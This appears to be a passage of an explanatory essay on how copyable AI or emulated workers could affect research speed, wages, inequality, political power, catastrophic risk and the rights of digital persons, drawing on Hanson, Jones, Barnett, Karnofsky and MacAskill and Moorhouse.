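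These figures leave out laboratories. To include them, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking accounts for 70% of research effort and physical work and equipment for 30%, with σ = 1. If physical work and equipment stay constant, thinking has to increase nearly 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold. That is about the increase they allow for, and still far below ten million.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion depends on their choice of σ. At σ = 0.5, with the same shares, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and make progress about 2.5 times as fast. Unless society also built many more laboratories, a century of progress would then take about 40 years, even if ideas did not get any harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to build them, and expect AI to design much better experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

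They also concede, in a footnote crediting Phil Trammell, that λ might fall as researchers multiply, because the work that many people can do at once would run out. In the version they tried, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress 13 times as fast. That is barely enough for a century of progress in a decade, even assuming that ideas do not get harder to find. They still consider that pace more likely than not. This seems reasonable for mathematics and software, but for technology as a whole it requires many more experiments as well as more thinking.

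### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson illustrated his wage prediction with a contract lawyer who is a brain emulation. She agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers cannot prevent this by refusing to be copied, because copies of one willing lawyer can fill the whole market.

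Suppose 10,000 lawyers earn $120,000 a year each, a copy costs $30,000 a year in hardware, electricity and loan payments, and lawyers' pay halves each time their number quadruples. Pay falls to $60,000 when there are 40,000 lawyers, including copies, and to $30,000 when there are 160,000, at which point nobody has a reason to make another copy. Lawyers' total pay has risen from $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion, but each human lawyer earns a quarter of what they used to.

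If society could cheaply copy only scientists, their pay would fall, while most other people's pay would probably rise as technology improved. This would not require explosive growth.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considered AI that can do every job. Wages then depend on how much an extra worker adds to output. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, equipment 30% and land 10%. If AI increases the number of workers tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If equipment also increases tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel that fall. Ten times as many researchers would eventually improve technology by more than that, even at β = 3.1.

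Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after such AI arrives. But technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, land and energy will still be scarce, and further copies will push wages down to what it costs to power an AI worker. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these probabilities guesses, and his model gives only the direction of the effects, not their timing.

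### Jobs that still need people

Wages could rise instead if some essential tasks still needed people. Hanson's example is mass-produced cars, which raised pay for machinists and car designers but lowered it for saddle makers. Jones expects similar differences today. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks can raise radiologists' pay because people still have to do the rest, whereas self-driving cars do all of a taxi driver's work.

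The size of the gain depends on how essential the work that isn't automated is. In the earlier example from Jones and Tonetti, perfect machines do all the work that people can do remotely on a computer, and output rises by 19%. The same formula implies that people in other jobs would earn about 78% more, while office work would pay nothing. As former office workers retrained as electricians, electricians' pay would fall back.

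Some economists argue that people will always have work because two parties can gain from trade even when one is more productive. Barnett replies that such trade puts no lower limit on wages. If a copy can do an hour of anybody's work for a dollar, no employer needs to pay a person more than that.

People might still prefer human workers for some things. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, pointed out that chess is more popular than ever although a phone can beat the world's best player. Shulman doubts that this preference will protect many jobs. If incomes are fairly equal, a parent has to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a human nanny's time, and he thinks few parents would do that if a robot were the better nanny. But incomes might be very unequal, and rich owners of machines could easily afford human nannies, cooks and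 musicians.

### Who owns the copies

If machines do most of the work, most income goes to their owners. Hanson expects the wealth of people who own land or machine businesses to grow about as fast as the economy. If output doubled every year, $10,000 growing at that rate would become $320,000 in five years, while someone with no savings and no job would still have nothing.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), found this future comforting. In his view, machines would dominate people no more than a company's employees dominate its shareholders. This comparison works for people who own shares, but many own none. In another Econlib post, Caplan reports that he and Hanson largely agree that people could live well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to keep running.

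Hanson suggested in 1994 that workers protect themselves by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. He also preferred taxing copies and compensating the losers over a ban on copying. He acknowledged that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. He argued that delaying the technology would make inequality worse, because computers would be cheaper by then and copies of the first few dozen people could take almost every job before anyone else could compete.

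Jones thinks an economy that could replace most workers would be rich enough to make everybody better off, so whether everybody benefited would depend on politics. But *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and the future of work, argues that replacing human labour could weaken people's influence over society. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. A government that relied on copies for work and revenue would have less reason to share the gains, so people would be safer if they secured their share before losing that influence.

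### Power and slow institutions

A short delay matters much more when growth is fast. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one adopts copied labour two years before the other. If the early adopter grows two percentage points a year faster, its economy is about 4% larger when the other country adopts. If its economy doubles every year while the other stands still, it is four times as large. According to the introduction to Shulman's interview, a country that held back could face rivals with economies 1,000 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries might grow faster than democracies, because they can save more and ignore environmental rules. Latecomers could catch up once the leader ran short of energy or land, unless the leader had used its advantage to stop them.

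Faster research could overwhelm governments even without explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

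Faster research does not necessarily make political crises unfold faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people use that time better, but parliaments, courts and voters would still need time to understand the advice.

Cheap copies could also disrupt elections. If every copy of a person could vote, anyone who paid for a million copies could buy a million votes. If no copy could vote, a large part of the population would have no say in its laws. All the copies of one person could share a single vote, but after decades of separate lives they might agree on very little. Hanson expected that the rule of one person, one vote would have to change, and thought that large families of copies could easily find someone to represent them.

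Karnofsky worries that a ruler of digital people could stay in power permanently. Whoever controlled the computers could program the citizens' environment so that nobody inside it could remove the ruler, though outsiders could still attack the computers. The same method could instead protect basic rights permanently. Both uses require digital citizens, so faster research alone would not create this danger.

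### Why harms could come first

Jones argues that weak links would delay the benefits of AI but might bring its harms sooner, because improving one essential task helps little while damaging one can stop everything. He gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the formula for essential tasks with σ = 0.5, perfecting a task that receives 2% of income raises total output by only 2%, as in the earlier software example. Cutting the task's output by 90% lowers total output by 15%, and cutting it by 99% lowers total output by 66%. Backup systems and quick repairs would reduce the damage, but the possible loss is still much larger than the possible gain.

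Attackers face weak links too. Starting a pandemic requires designing a pathogen, getting the materials, growing it and releasing it, so AI that helps only with the design might not help much. But cheap copies of a skilled virologist could advise on every step. Defenders also have to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that advances in AI and biology are raising the risk of a lethal human-made pathogen, whether by accident or on purpose, but that experts disagree strongly about how large that risk is.

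Jones estimated how much it would be worth spending to avoid such a catastrophe. American policy values preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of output a year, even without counting the benefit to future generations. This assumes the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, it would be worth spending a tenth as much. Jones considers $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify, and suggests a tax on AI chips to help pay for it.

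### Time to adjust, and the benefits

Slow adoption would make many of these changes easier to manage. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws its title's conclusion from Jones's work, and Jones wants governments to use those years to prepare. Workers would have time to retrain and save, and governments could test ways of sharing the gains. Slow adoption would give less protection against weapons, because a criminal with a computer doesn't have to wait for hospitals and other institutions to adopt the technology.

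Some of the largest benefits might barely affect growth statistics. Conversable Economist points out that people discuss AI's effects on jobs and output much more than its possible benefits for health, such as faster progress against cancer. A cheap cure could add years to millions of lives while reducing hospital spending. These benefits, like those Amodei predicts for biology, require faster research and trials, but not an economy that doubles every year.

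Material abundance requires machines that can make goods as well as design them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think everyone could eventually live as today's billionaires do. Some of what billionaires own, such as beach houses, is too scarce for everyone to have. But many of the services they buy, such as private tutoring and constant medical attention, depend on other people's time, and copies could make these services cheap.

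### If the copies are persons

Cheap labour would have to be judged very differently if the workers were persons. Karnofsky and Hanson both discuss whether brain emulations would be persons. Hanson accepts that some people would doubt whether an emulation feels anything, but expects many others to believe that it does. Karnofsky assumes that digital people would be as conscious as we are.

On that assumption, Karnofsky thinks a society of digital people would need to guarantee them basic human rights. Whoever controlled a digital person's surroundings could have almost unlimited power over them. If computer owners could run anything on their machines, they could experiment on copies without consent or force them to work. Hanson adds that torture would leave no physical evidence, and that a single stolen copy could be duplicated into millions of slaves. But with good protection, digital people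 could live without hunger, disease or violence.

Freedom from slavery might not be enough to protect copies. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes copies who are legally free but rent their bodies or owe money for them. Those who couldn't pay would face eviction or repossession, which for a digital person could mean ceasing to run. If wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, any copy who lost a job would be in danger. Somebody, perhaps whoever made the copy, would therefore have to pay for its right to exist.

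Hanson argues that copies would not regret being poor, because people who agree to be copied prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But the original, who makes the choice, keeps the spouse, the home and the savings, while the copy starts with a debt. Hanson also opposes treating copies as property, and thinks the best way to keep the peace would be to let them live, work and trade with everyone else.

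Temporary copies raise the hardest questions. Suppose a scientist makes 100 copies to work on a problem, planning to end all but the one that solves it. The scientist agreed to this before the copying, when they were all the same person. A month later, each of the other 99 would have its own memories and perhaps a reason to change its mind. If consent has to be ongoing, the scientist could not end a copy that wanted to continue.

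It is also unclear whether ending a copy would be a death. One possible view is that the person loses only what happened since the copying, which Hanson compares to forgetting a party because you were too drunk. This view is more convincing for a copy that has existed for an hour than for one that has worked for ten years and made friends. Hanson expects people who hold it to make more copies and eventually outnumber those who don't. If he is right, widespread acceptance would be poor evidence that ending copies is harmless, because the people who objected would have left fewer copies.

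Karnofsky suggests that temporary copies could retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly to save money. A copy that costs $25,000 a year at full speed would cost about $25 a year at a thousandth of that speed, and would experience about nine hours per calendar year. But if a scientist made 100 temporary copies every working day, there would be about 250,000 retired copies after ten years, and running them would cost more than $6 million a year.
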